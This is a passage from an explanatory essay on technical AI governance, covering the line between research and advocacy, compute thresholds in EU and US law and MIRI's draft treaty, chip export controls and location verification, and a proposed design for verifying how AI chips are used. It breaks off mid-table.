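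The letter concerns technical research, but it is advocacy because it states a position without offering evidence for it. Its wording also served to attract signatures. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) strongly supported the letter and described one of its phrases as deliberately ambiguous. He thought the drafters had said about as much as they could without losing signatories. He also quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who went through the text clause by clause and accused it of "softpedaling" the danger. Vagueness about a central term would be a defect in a research paper, but here it let people with different beliefs sign the same letter. The letter names no bill, so it would probably not have been direct lobbying even if a charity had sent it to every member of Congress.

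MIRI's draft international agreement, published on 18 November 2025, is harder to classify as research or advocacy. It would halt dangerous advances in AI while preserving access to current applications, mainly by limiting the scale of training and restricting some research. Writing such a text is policy development, and MIRI says openly on its *Research* page that it pursues a halt through discussions with policymakers.

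The agreement is therefore part of a campaign, but some of the team's later research could weaken the case for it. Within about a week, the MIRI team blog carried posts on secret projects inside member countries and on countries that refuse to join. Both posts answer common objections, so a good advocate might have written them anyway. Better evidence came in December 2025, when the team published an analysis arguing that "catch-up algorithmic progress" might be as fast as 60-fold a year. If developers need far less compute each year to match an existing model, a fixed limit on training compute becomes less effective sooner, which is a problem for an agreement built around such limits. This evidence is still mixed, because rapid progress also supports MIRI's warnings that the danger is urgent.

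The fourth document combines research and advocacy. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, assessed the letter's claims and then made 23 recommendations. The assessment reads like policy research. It found empirical support for rapid progress towards automated AI research, but much less certainty about how far automation would speed up AI progress or what risks would follow. It also reported that Anthropic's own benchmarks suggested its recent models had improved faster than the earlier trend, while independent benchmarks from the research organisation Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration.

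The recommendations are policy development and, in places, advocacy. The institute wants Congress to give CAISI, the US testing body, at least $84 million a year. Six recommendations concern verification and include a consortium of government and industry, prize competitions and a demonstration data centre whose workloads outsiders could check. The institute also says Congress "should pass" the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would restrict exports of advanced chips to China, and the Chip Security Act, which would require chips to verify their location. It suggests wording to add to a third bill, on sharing information about threats.

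In their public summary, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues admitted that they were not certain the benefits of pacing would outweigh the downsides. They chose measures that should cost little, or help in other ways, even if the feared risks never appear. The publication test checks for this kind of candour, and the institute's main text on export controls has less of it. That text includes an estimate that tighter controls could raise America's advantage in computing power over China from about 10 times to well over 100 times, but it does not set out a case against the controls. A reader therefore has reason to treat the two parts of the report differently.

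US lobbying law might separate a report's research from its advocacy. A charity would not be doing grass roots lobbying if it published a report that endorsed bills but didn't urge readers to contact Congress. If its staff gave the same report to a senator, the passages endorsing those bills would count as direct lobbying unless the research exception covered them.

Classifying documents, or parts of documents, makes more sense than classifying people. Fist also co-wrote Reuel and Bucknall's catalogue. Khan helped to draft Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), *When AI Builds AI*, which reports the findings of a workshop on automated AI research. The introduction to Fist and Khan's *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, the first part of their summary, invited people working in US policy to contact them.

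### Whether the research can be neutral

One objection to separating research from advocacy is that researchers cannot study everything, so their choice of which tool to build favours some policies over others. For example, a project run with MIRI's team investigates limiting the connections between chips as a way to verify that the chips are not training a model. That tool would be most useful to governments that want to forbid training while allowing people to use existing models. A team that preferred to regulate through testing would have worked on better tests instead.

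A tool can also change politics by existing. The Institute for Progress argues that without better verification, pacing AI development could become "a euphemism for pausing it", because governments would have to rely on crude measures such as shutting down data centres. On this view, verification makes moderate agreements easier. But it also makes a slowdown easier to order, and people who oppose any slowdown may reasonably not want that option to exist. Mowshowitz mentions critics who see "international tyranny" even in the groundwork for a deal. Someone who thinks these critics are wrong can still accept that building the groundwork is a political act.

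Funders and employers add to the worry. MIRI's researchers, for example, work on questions that a halt to AI development would raise. The verification consortium that the Institute for Progress proposes would include the AI industry in its leadership and use hardware donated by AI companies. These companies would then help decide how outsiders check their claims, and might prefer methods that reveal little.

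Researchers can reply that a motive does not make a result false. MIRI, for example, concludes in a paper listed on its *Research* page that tests can show that a model has at least a certain level of capability but cannot establish an upper limit. This conclusion is convenient for an organisation that doubts that testing can make AI development safe, but Reuel and Bucknall, who take no position on a halt, reached much the same conclusion about outside testing. Anyone who disagrees can try to produce a test that sets an upper limit. The reply works well against the charge that the findings are biased, but it does not answer the charge about which questions researchers choose.

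People with opposed policy aims want some of the same technical tools. MIRI wants to stop frontier development, while the Institute for Progress wants to minimise any slowdown in the spread of existing AI, and even its "paced" development might be much faster than today's. Both want verification, but both also think governments may one day need to limit frontier development. Someone who rejects all such limits will find little of use in this work. Reuel and Bucknall do not claim to be neutral on that point either, since they argue that technical progress would make AI governance more robust on the whole.

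A more practical answer to the worry about funders is to let opponents test the tools. The Institute for Progress proposes a contest in which teams run real AI workloads under mock agreements. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement without being caught, or for proving that another team had broken it. A method that survived the contest would deserve some trust, whoever funded it. The contest is still only a proposal, and its organisers would choose which agreements to test.

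### The charge of techno-solutionism

Reuel and Bucknall describe techno-solutionism as relying solely on technical fixes for complex social problems, many of which involve values. They name two of its dangers, a lack of democratic oversight and fixes that create further problems.

The Institute for Progress report shows how this could happen. It recommends that CAISI, a technical body, draft guidelines that include thresholds for "unacceptable risk" from AI systems that automate AI research. Measurement can help estimate a risk but cannot settle how much risk the public should accept. The institute wants CAISI to take input publicly, but its list of parties, which is not meant to be complete, names only AI companies, firms in their supply chain and expert evaluators. The institute also writes that only democratically accountable leaders have the legitimacy to coordinate a large shift of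 resources. Even so, a threshold drafted by specialists could easily become the default before any elected body debates it.

Reuel and Bucknall largely accept the criticism. They write that solving every problem in their catalogue would not solve AI governance, and that some problems need mainly non-technical solutions, such as giving the countries that AI affects a proper say in international decisions. They therefore don't claim too much, but their caveats don't prevent an official from favoring a technical fix because it avoids a political argument.

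Researchers can restrain that official somewhat by publishing discouraging results. Technical researchers raised many of the doubts about watermarking, for example, while policymakers were enthusiastic about it. MIRI's team likewise advised a US government institute to stress in its draft guidance that capability evaluations are uncertain, and to describe them less optimistically.

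## Counting compute, setting thresholds and locating chips

Governments can control compute more easily than the other two technical inputs to an AI system, data and algorithms. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made this argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, and most later work builds on it. They credit a 2018 paper by Hwang as among the first to highlight the role of compute in governance.

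Large clusters of chips are hard to hide. By one estimate, 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would draw more than 25 megawatts, before counting cooling and networking. The buildings that house such clusters can cover several football fields and need permits and a large power supply. Whoever holds a chip can also shut out a user, by unplugging it if necessary, and two people cannot use the same processing power at once. An algorithm, by contrast, is almost impossible to take back after publication. The US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s.

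Chips are also easy to count, and each has measurable specifications such as speed and memory. Finally, very few firms make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) adds that only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. A government with influence over a handful of companies can therefore affect the world's supply.

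Most industries face rules on how people use their products. Sastry and colleagues expect some for AI too, but doubt that they would be enough for the most severe risks. A single copy of a trained model runs on relatively few chips, and thieves can copy the weights, so a regulator could not expect to find every copy. Training a frontier model takes far more chips in one place, and it happens before there are finished weights to steal.

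Sastry and colleagues write that computing power can be "easily measured, reported, and verified", which is truer of hardware than of training. In a footnote, they distinguish a cluster's capacity, which depends on the number and quality of its chips, from the amount of computation that went into a particular model. Export controls mostly concern capacity, while compute thresholds concern the computation that went into a model. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on self-reported company figures for the latter, and none has an independent technical way to check them.

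### How to estimate the compute behind a model

Engineers estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are mostly the network's weights, and a token is a fragment of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the model performs roughly two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust each weight, which takes about four more operations per weight and brings the total to the six in the formula.

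For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 10 per cent below 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

With the chips assumed in the earlier 10^26 example (10^15 operations per second each, used at 40 per cent of capacity), a cluster of 10,000 would perform 10^25 operations in 29 days, and a cluster of 1,000 would take a little over nine months. These times are sensitive to the assumptions. For example, the larger cluster would need 39 days at 30 per cent of capacity.

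The developer knows the size of the model and the dataset before training starts, so it can predict whether training will exceed a threshold. But many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token, and only those count in the formula. If the model in the example used 20 billion of its 100 billion parameters at a time, its total would fall to 1.8 × 10^24 operations. The formula also doesn't fit reinforcement learning well, because much of the computation there goes into generating the model's own attempts at a task.

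### Thresholds in force and proposed

One of the EU's two compute thresholds helps define general-purpose models. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a model is treated as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. An earlier Commission working paper had suggested 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The guidelines build on a passage in the AI Act that associates generality with at least a billion parameters. By the formula, a model with a billion parameters would need nearly 17 trillion training tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP, so the criterion excludes many small models.

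A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider must assess and reduce that risk. The Commission can also designate models itself, according to the copy of the guidelines published by PPC Land (2025). Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it, and must explain how they calculated the figure, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

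A separate threshold applies to companies that modify someone else's model. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, they take on a provider's duties if the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the model in the example, that would be 3 × 10^24 FLOP, far more than most customers would use to adapt a model.

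In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it. States have since adopted the same threshold. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Congress may yet override some of these state laws. The latest version of a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would reportedly displace only state laws that are less strict (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

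MIRI's draft agreement sets much lower thresholds with much stronger effects. Koopmanschap and Barten list these thresholds alongside those of other treaty proposals.

| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10^23 FLOP | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, with further duties |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Transparency and incident reports; a published safety framework if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million |
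| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 operations | Safety and reporting duties on large developers |
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring of the training run |
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10^23 FLOP of post-training | Prohibition |
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10^24 FLOP | Prohibition |
| MIRI's draft agreement | More than 16 H100 chips or equivalent | Control of the cluster |

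The draft agreement would thus prohibit the model in the example, which uses nine times the permitted compute, while California's law would not cover it. The agreement's limit on clusters is strict so that a cheat with a cluster just under the limit could not break the main prohibition quickly. On the assumptions above, 16 chips would take 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and about five years to perform 10^24. But 16 chips fit in two standard servers, which inspectors would find much harder to locate than a data centre.

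### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a company whose largest model used a tenth of the compute set by a threshold will cross that threshold in about 20 months. A fixed threshold that at first covers only a few exceptional models will therefore come to cover many ordinary ones.

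In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the following months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, along with a way for companies to rebut the presumption of risk. The Commission can change the threshold on its own through a delegated act, without reopening the AI Act. The EU's 2026 "Omnibus" law postponed many duties on high-risk systems but left the general-purpose rules on schedule, according to the National Law Review.

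Algorithms also improve, so developers need less compute to reach the same level of capability. Estimates of the rate vary widely. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months (plausibly five to 14), a nearly threefold improvement each year. The MIRI analysis described earlier suggested that progress might be as fast as 60-fold a year for developers catching up with existing abilities. The estimates differ partly because Epoch AI looked at how well models predict text, while MIRI looked at how little compute followers would need to match the leaders.

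A capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would need 10^24 FLOP after about two years at the slower rate, or after about seven months at the faster one. A legislature could keep up with the slower rate by revising its threshold every year or so, but it could hardly keep up with the faster one.

A law meant to burden only the most advanced developers should raise its threshold as spending grows, while a treaty meant to keep everyone away from a particular dangerous capability should lower its threshold as algorithms improve. Raising the EU's threshold of 10^25 would spare companies that are no longer near the frontier, but their models may be as capable as the ones that worried legislators when they chose that number. Anyone who proposes a new threshold has to decide whether the rule should cover only the most advanced developers or anyone whose models are dangerous.

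Lower thresholds are harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten split enforcement of a treaty into preventing people from using monitored chips to break it, making sure new chips enter monitored facilities, and finding hidden chips. They argue that the first two remain technically feasible as the threshold falls, since inspectors can shut down a monitored facility and the few factories that make chips are easy to watch. Finding hidden chips becomes infeasible first. Satellites reliably spot data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A cluster of 1,000 H100s, a tenth of that size, could still perform 10^24 operations in a month.

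Public records would only partly help with the search. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the data centres of only 15 per cent. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources, so a government with spies and subpoena powers would find more. Even so, hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner. If a treaty tracked every new chip from the factory, this would be a serious problem only at the start.

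### Inference, reinforcement learning and scattered sites

The growing use of computation after pre-training weakens thresholds further. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a capability that takes 10^26 training FLOP for a model that answers in one go might take only 10^24 for one that reasons at length or picks the best of many attempts. The EU threshold and the revoked American one both ignore this extra computation. Ansari also cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who identified four ways to build a frontier model while staying under a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model that someone has already trained, or skip additional training and use unusually large amounts of compute for inference.

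One response is to count inference as well. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute, which it calls "straightforward, albeit imperfect". Logarithms suit the purpose because performance tends to improve with each multiplication of compute, not with each fixed addition. With equal weights, using 100 times as much inference compute raises the score by the same amount as using 100 times as much training compute.

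A developer fixes a model's training compute once, but users can change the inference compute with every question. A regulator cannot tell from the developer's report whether a customer will later run the model a thousand times on the same problem. Regulators could instead supervise inference directly, and Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for doing so, such as usage monitoring by cloud providers. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but Ansari judges none of them adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

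Reinforcement learning is less of a problem for the law if its compute is counted, as it is under the EU threshold, which refers to cumulative compute. If the developer in the example used 15 per cent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, the total would rise to about 1.04 × 10^25 and the presumption of systemic risk would apply. MIRI's separate limit on post-training covers cases in which someone downloads a published model and improves it without having done the pre-training.

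Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem for detection than for thresholds. In ordinary pre-training, the chips must constantly exchange updates to the weights, so developers keep them close together on very fast connections. In reinforcement learning, each site can spend most of its time generating attempts on its own and communicate less often. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that this suits training spread over several locations. A developer could, for example, divide 10,000 chips among ten sites, each well below the size that satellites reliably detect. The total would still count towards a threshold if the company reported it honestly, but a company that hid it would be much harder to catch. Sastry and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that decentralised training could make compute harder to detect.

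### The threshold as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these criticisms but reply that a threshold only has to identify which models deserve a closer look. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes compute as a proxy that governments use for capabilities and risks. Unlike tests of the model itself, a regulator can apply this proxy before training begins and require an audit or risk assessment in advance. Thresholds also affect very few companies. According to the same paper, only a few can carry out frontier training runs, and each does so only once or twice a year.

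This defence works better for 10^26 FLOP than for 10^25, now that tens of models are approaching or passing the lower number. Its strength also depends on what follows the filter. If crossing a threshold leads to an evaluation, the developer of a harmless model loses some time and money. If it leads to a prohibition, as in MIRI's draft, no second stage can correct the mistake of stopping a harmless model. MIRI would reply that evaluations are too unreliable to serve as that second stage, but that is a reason to reject the filter defence rather than a way to meet its conditions.

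A compute threshold can also let dangerous models through. Sastry and colleagues mention specialised models, such as military ones, that could pose major risks with little compute. The Commission's power to designate models below 10^25 deals with part of this problem, but only if somebody notices the model. Ansari concludes that thresholds are useful for identifying potentially capable models but don't measure how people use a model after training. That seems right, and it means the threshold's exact position matters less than whether a regulator has good tests for models above it and some way to find out what is happening below it.

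### Chip specifications and the Nvidia A800

Rules about hardware face a similar difficulty, because a manufacturer can design a chip to fall just outside them. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that combined high processing speed with a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but had a connection of 400 gigabytes per second, so Nvidia could sell it without a licence.

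The government had reasoned that slower connections would make chips less useful for training large models, which requires many chips to exchange data quickly. Slower connections did make the chips less useful, but not by enough, because engineers can arrange the work so that chips communicate less, and many AI tasks need only a few chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek later reported that it had trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, newer Nvidia chips with similarly slowed connections.

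In October 2023 the government dropped the connection speed condition and based the rule on processing performance, including performance relative to the chip's size. The A800 then needed a licence. Choosing specifications is therefore fairly ordinary technical governance work. It requires working out which properties of a chip matter for the use that worries the government, and how a competent engineer would respond to a rule that limited only one of them. Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments periodically revisit the list of controlled technologies. In this case, the government revised the rule after a year.

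### How to find out where a chip is

Export restrictions also fail if smugglers can evade them. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the usual method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China, then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to as many as 10,000, which by the calculation above is enough for a 10^25 training run in a month. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for chip tracking, estimates that smugglers shipped 140,000 chips in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion.

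Engineers can narrow down where a chip is by measuring how long it takes to reply to a message. Suppose a company claims to keep a chip in Kuala Lumpur. A trusted "landmark" server in the city sends the chip a message and receives a reply 2 milliseconds later, so the signal spent at most 1 millisecond travelling each way. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond and nothing travels faster, so the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, so the true distance is probably under 200 kilometres.

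A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so delays can only make the chip look farther away than it is. A busy network may therefore cast suspicion on an honest owner, but it cannot help a dishonest one pass the check. High precision is often unnecessary. The Chinese island of Hainan is well over 1,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a reply that reaches Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds of the query would show that the chip is not in Hainan.

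The delay shows only that some device is nearby. Attestation, a signed statement by a device about its identity or software, connects the reply to a particular chip. The chip holds a secret cryptographic key, and the server sends it a fresh random number to sign. Nobody can record the answer in advance, because the number isn't known until the server sends it. Using an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur to forward the message to the real chip in China doesn't help either, since the extra journey takes time. The time the chip takes to sign makes the upper limit on its distance somewhat looser, but the limit is still valid.

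The obvious remaining attack is to extract the key from the chip and put it in a device that stays behind in Malaysia. Anti-tamper hardware is meant to prevent this. The security modules that banks use to protect their keys, for example, have sensors around the circuits and erase the keys if anyone breaks in. Seals that only reveal a break-in are cheaper, but an inspector has to visit to check them. AI chips are hard to protect because they run hot, need maintenance and may end up in the laboratory of a state that can work on the problem for years and use many chips. Reuel and Bucknall list self-destruction on tampering as an open question, so a government should not yet assume that a key is safe from a determined state.

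An owner can also disconnect the chip. An export officer then cannot tell where the chip has gone, but does know which customer to visit, which may be very useful to an agency that cannot inspect everyone. Location checks also do not show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet, and the chips will correctly report that they are in Malaysia. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule against this kind of remote access. The rule also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Finding out what a chip has computed is a separate and harder problem.

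### Bills and products in late 2026

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original House bill would have required manufacturers to build location verification into chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). That July, the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location verification.

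In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a weaker version of the bill by 42 votes to none. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), this version did not require companies to install location tracking or remote shut-off, and it accepted some existing business practices as security mechanisms. The committee nevertheless published a statement from a supporter who said the bill advanced the president's plan by "implementing location verification".

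The Korea Times reported in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) that by November the Senate had put the Chip Security Act in its version of the annual defence bill. In early December, congressional leaders cleared it for the final version, according to unnamed sources cited by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. It was not yet law, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require "location tracking or inventory monitoring" for advanced chips sent abroad. Because either would suffice, a company might comply by keeping good records, without ever measuring a signal delay.

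In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software for data-centre operators to monitor their chips. According to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, which cites Reuters, the software estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as an IP address lookup. The finished product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. It uses Nvidia's attestation service to check cryptographically that a chip is genuine and its configuration intact.

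On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that it would make its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 chips, about half a per cent of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no timetable and no exact method for checking locations during audits. The tool's attestation covers only Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It leaves out the older H100, which vendors were selling openly in a Shenzhen market, although Transformer reports that researchers had demonstrated location checks on that chip.

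The Semiconductor Industry Association had warned that the mechanisms in the Chip Security Act were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's announcement makes it harder to argue that they are infeasible. They are still largely untested against smugglers, because the operators who installed the software when it was optional presumably had the least to hide.

### Surveillance, trust and lost sales

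A chip that reports its location to an American company could perhaps also report what its owner is computing, or stop working on command. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks of this kind in the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denies that its products contain backdoors, kill switches or spyware, according to Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location*.

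Campaigners for the Chip Security Act reply that location checks need none of these things. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the technology requires no hardware changes and protects privacy "without enabling government surveillance". This is largely correct for the signal-delay method itself. The server identifies which chip has replied and estimates how far away it is, and needs no information about what the chip is computing.

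Fleet Intelligence collects much more, because Nvidia designed it as a maintenance tool. It records power use, memory traffic, errors and how busy each chip is, and sends the data to a service that Nvidia hosts. Someone with access to these records could learn a lot about a company's operations, perhaps including when it starts a large training run. Nvidia says the software can read data but cannot change how a chip works. The software is open source, so customers can check what it sends. A law could protect customers better by requiring the location reply and leaving the rest optional.

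Sastry and colleagues list threats to personal privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and the concentration of power among the risks of compute governance. They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone and using privacy-preserving technology. A rule confined to data-centre chips would follow the first recommendation by sparing people's home computers. It would do less about the concentration of power, because a government that knew where the world's AI chips were would have an advantage over other countries even if it never looked at anyone's data.

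Foreign buyers may also respond by buying elsewhere. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers then developed satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of those rules. He fears the same will happen with chips, and points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

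The satellite case is a fair warning, but the Huawei figures are weak evidence about the effects of location checks. Huawei made those gains in a market where American rules already restricted Nvidia's best chips, and before any law required tracking. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that tracking would increase exports, because officials could approve sales that they would otherwise refuse for fear of smuggling. Some sellers seem to agree. An executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt Nvidia's tool if this helped those customers get approval.

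China is unlikely to accept any of these assurances, and its doubts are reasonable. A Chinese buyer who is told that a chip has no hidden kill switch has only the manufacturer's word for it, much like a regulator given a self-reported compute figure. Publishing the software helps because Chinese engineers can read it, but they still cannot see what the manufacturer has built into the chip.

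## Verifying how AI chips were used

A regulator can know where a chip is without knowing what it has computed. The owner can supply records, but someone has to check that they are true. Researchers call the party that makes the claim the prover and the party that checks it the verifier. In an agreement between the United States and China, each country would be the prover for its own data centres and the verifier for the other's.

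Cankaya (2026) addresses the hardest version of this problem in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper that MIRI published in June. It assumes that each side's government conspires with all its companies and has some of the best hackers in the world. The paper is openly unfinished, and Cankaya posted a draft online to get engineers and security experts to point out its mistakes.

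### What each side fears

The verifier worries that the prover might train a prohibited model and leave it out of the records, or run an approved model for a prohibited purpose, such as a secret influence campaign. Cankaya considers misuse of an approved model the hardest violation to catch. The chips, the software and the model are all permitted, so only the content of the work reveals the violation.

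The prover fears theft, because an inspector who could read everything in a data centre could copy the model's weights, the training code and millions of customers' conversations. The check therefore has to reveal whether the prover kept the rules, and almost nothing else. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, because readings from a warhead can reveal secrets of its design. Researchers developed systems such as CIVET to address this. CIVET analyses the readings on simple hardware that both sides can examine, and shows the inspectors only whether the warhead passed.

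*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's job into checking four claims: the declared work happened as described, it obeyed the rules, the known data centres did no other large-scale work, and there are no unknown data centres. A sensible cheater would target whichever claim is easiest to fake, so the scheme is about as strong as its weakest check.

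### A design for existing data centres

A new generation of chips takes years to develop, and an agreement might come sooner. Cankaya therefore wanted equipment that engineers could add to existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than 10 per cent of the cost of the AI hardware and ideally less than 1 per cent. The design also avoids any processor that both sides would have to trust. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build such electronics and, according to Cankaya, succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In this design, both sides rely mostly on optical components, which either side can inspect.

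Workers begin installation by enclosing a group of servers containing perhaps a few hundred AI chips, so that data can enter or leave only through cables that the verifier monitors. Guards, cameras and radio sensors watch for data moving by any other route.

Each cable has a network tap, a device that copies the passing traffic. For a chatbot, this includes customers' requests and the model's answers. The tap divides the traffic into batches without interpreting it, and computes a hash of each batch, a short string of characters derived from the data. Changing a single letter of the data would produce a completely different hash, and it is impractical to recover the data from the hash. The tap sends out only the hashes.

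The prover keeps the data, along with a manifest of what each batch contains. The verifier already holds the hashes, which serve as a cryptographic commitment, so the prover can no longer alter the data unnoticed.

The prover also needs to know that the verifier's tap is not leaking secrets. An optical splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends. The prover computes the hashes independently and compares them with the tap's. It also passes the signal through its own relay, which removes anything hidden in the timing of the pulses. Another splitter lets the verifier confirm that the relay has not changed the hashes.

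Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and asks for a check. The request travels along a one-way link to a small cluster of computers, possibly only three racks, in a sealed room in the prover's building. The prover must supply the data that matches those hashes. If it has deleted or altered the data, it fails the check at once.

The prover, the verifier and a third party each provide a set of computers for the room. Each set re-runs the sampled request on the declared model and compares the result with the recorded answer. Fast AI chips are too complicated for anyone to be sure they haven't been sabotaged, so a much simpler computer manages them. It gives the chips the request but not the recorded answer, so a sabotaged chip cannot fake a match.

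The computers then check whether the work was allowed, for example whether the model is on an approved list. A result leaves the room only if all three sets of computers produce it, and only in a form that both sides settled in advance. If nothing is wrong, the verifier might receive just the list of hashes it asked about. If the results differ, the two sides investigate. Even a failure can reveal one bit of information, so the two sides would also agree on how many failures to tolerate.

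### What engineers have built so far

Nobody has built the whole system, but some of the parts are ordinary. Stock exchanges already tap their networks to keep timestamped records of trading. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies the tap in detail and reports a software simulation that ran at about 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built a device that removes hidden signals from network traffic at 100 gigabits per second, so the gap looks like an engineering problem. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost roughly as much as employing a few engineers for a few months.

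A prover could also run a secret computation inside the perimeter, and the tap would detect it only when the results left. This is enough for most purposes, because a trained model that can never leave the building is of limited use. But an answer of a few words is much easier to smuggle out than a model. Cankaya suggests supplementing the taps with an account of how busy the chips should have been, and with tests that fill the machines' memory with random data, leaving no room for anything else. The engineering firm Amodo Design has begun early experiments on the memory tests.

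Training is harder to verify than inference because it involves far more traffic between chips. The perimeter would have to enclose the entire training cluster, or the taps would have to sample much faster links. Cankaya proposes starting with inference and auditing finished models until methods for verifying training are ready. Until then, any agreement whose main purpose is to limit training would have a large gap in verification.

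*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes an older proposal by Shavit that deals with training directly. Software on each chip would occasionally save snapshots of the weights and record their hashes, and inspectors would check the developer's account of its training against logs from a sample of chips. They could do this by re-running short segments of the training to see whether one snapshot leads to the next. A dishonest developer might still invent a plausible series of snapshots, and Shavit left developing provably secure methods to future work.

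### How many records to check

If a fraction *p* of the records is forbidden and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1 record in 1,000 is forbidden, each check has a 0.999 chance of missing. The chance that 3,000 checks all miss is 0.999^3000, or about 5 per cent, so the verifier has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation.

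| Records checked | 1 in 100 forbidden | 1 in 1,000 forbidden | 1 in 10,000 forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1% |
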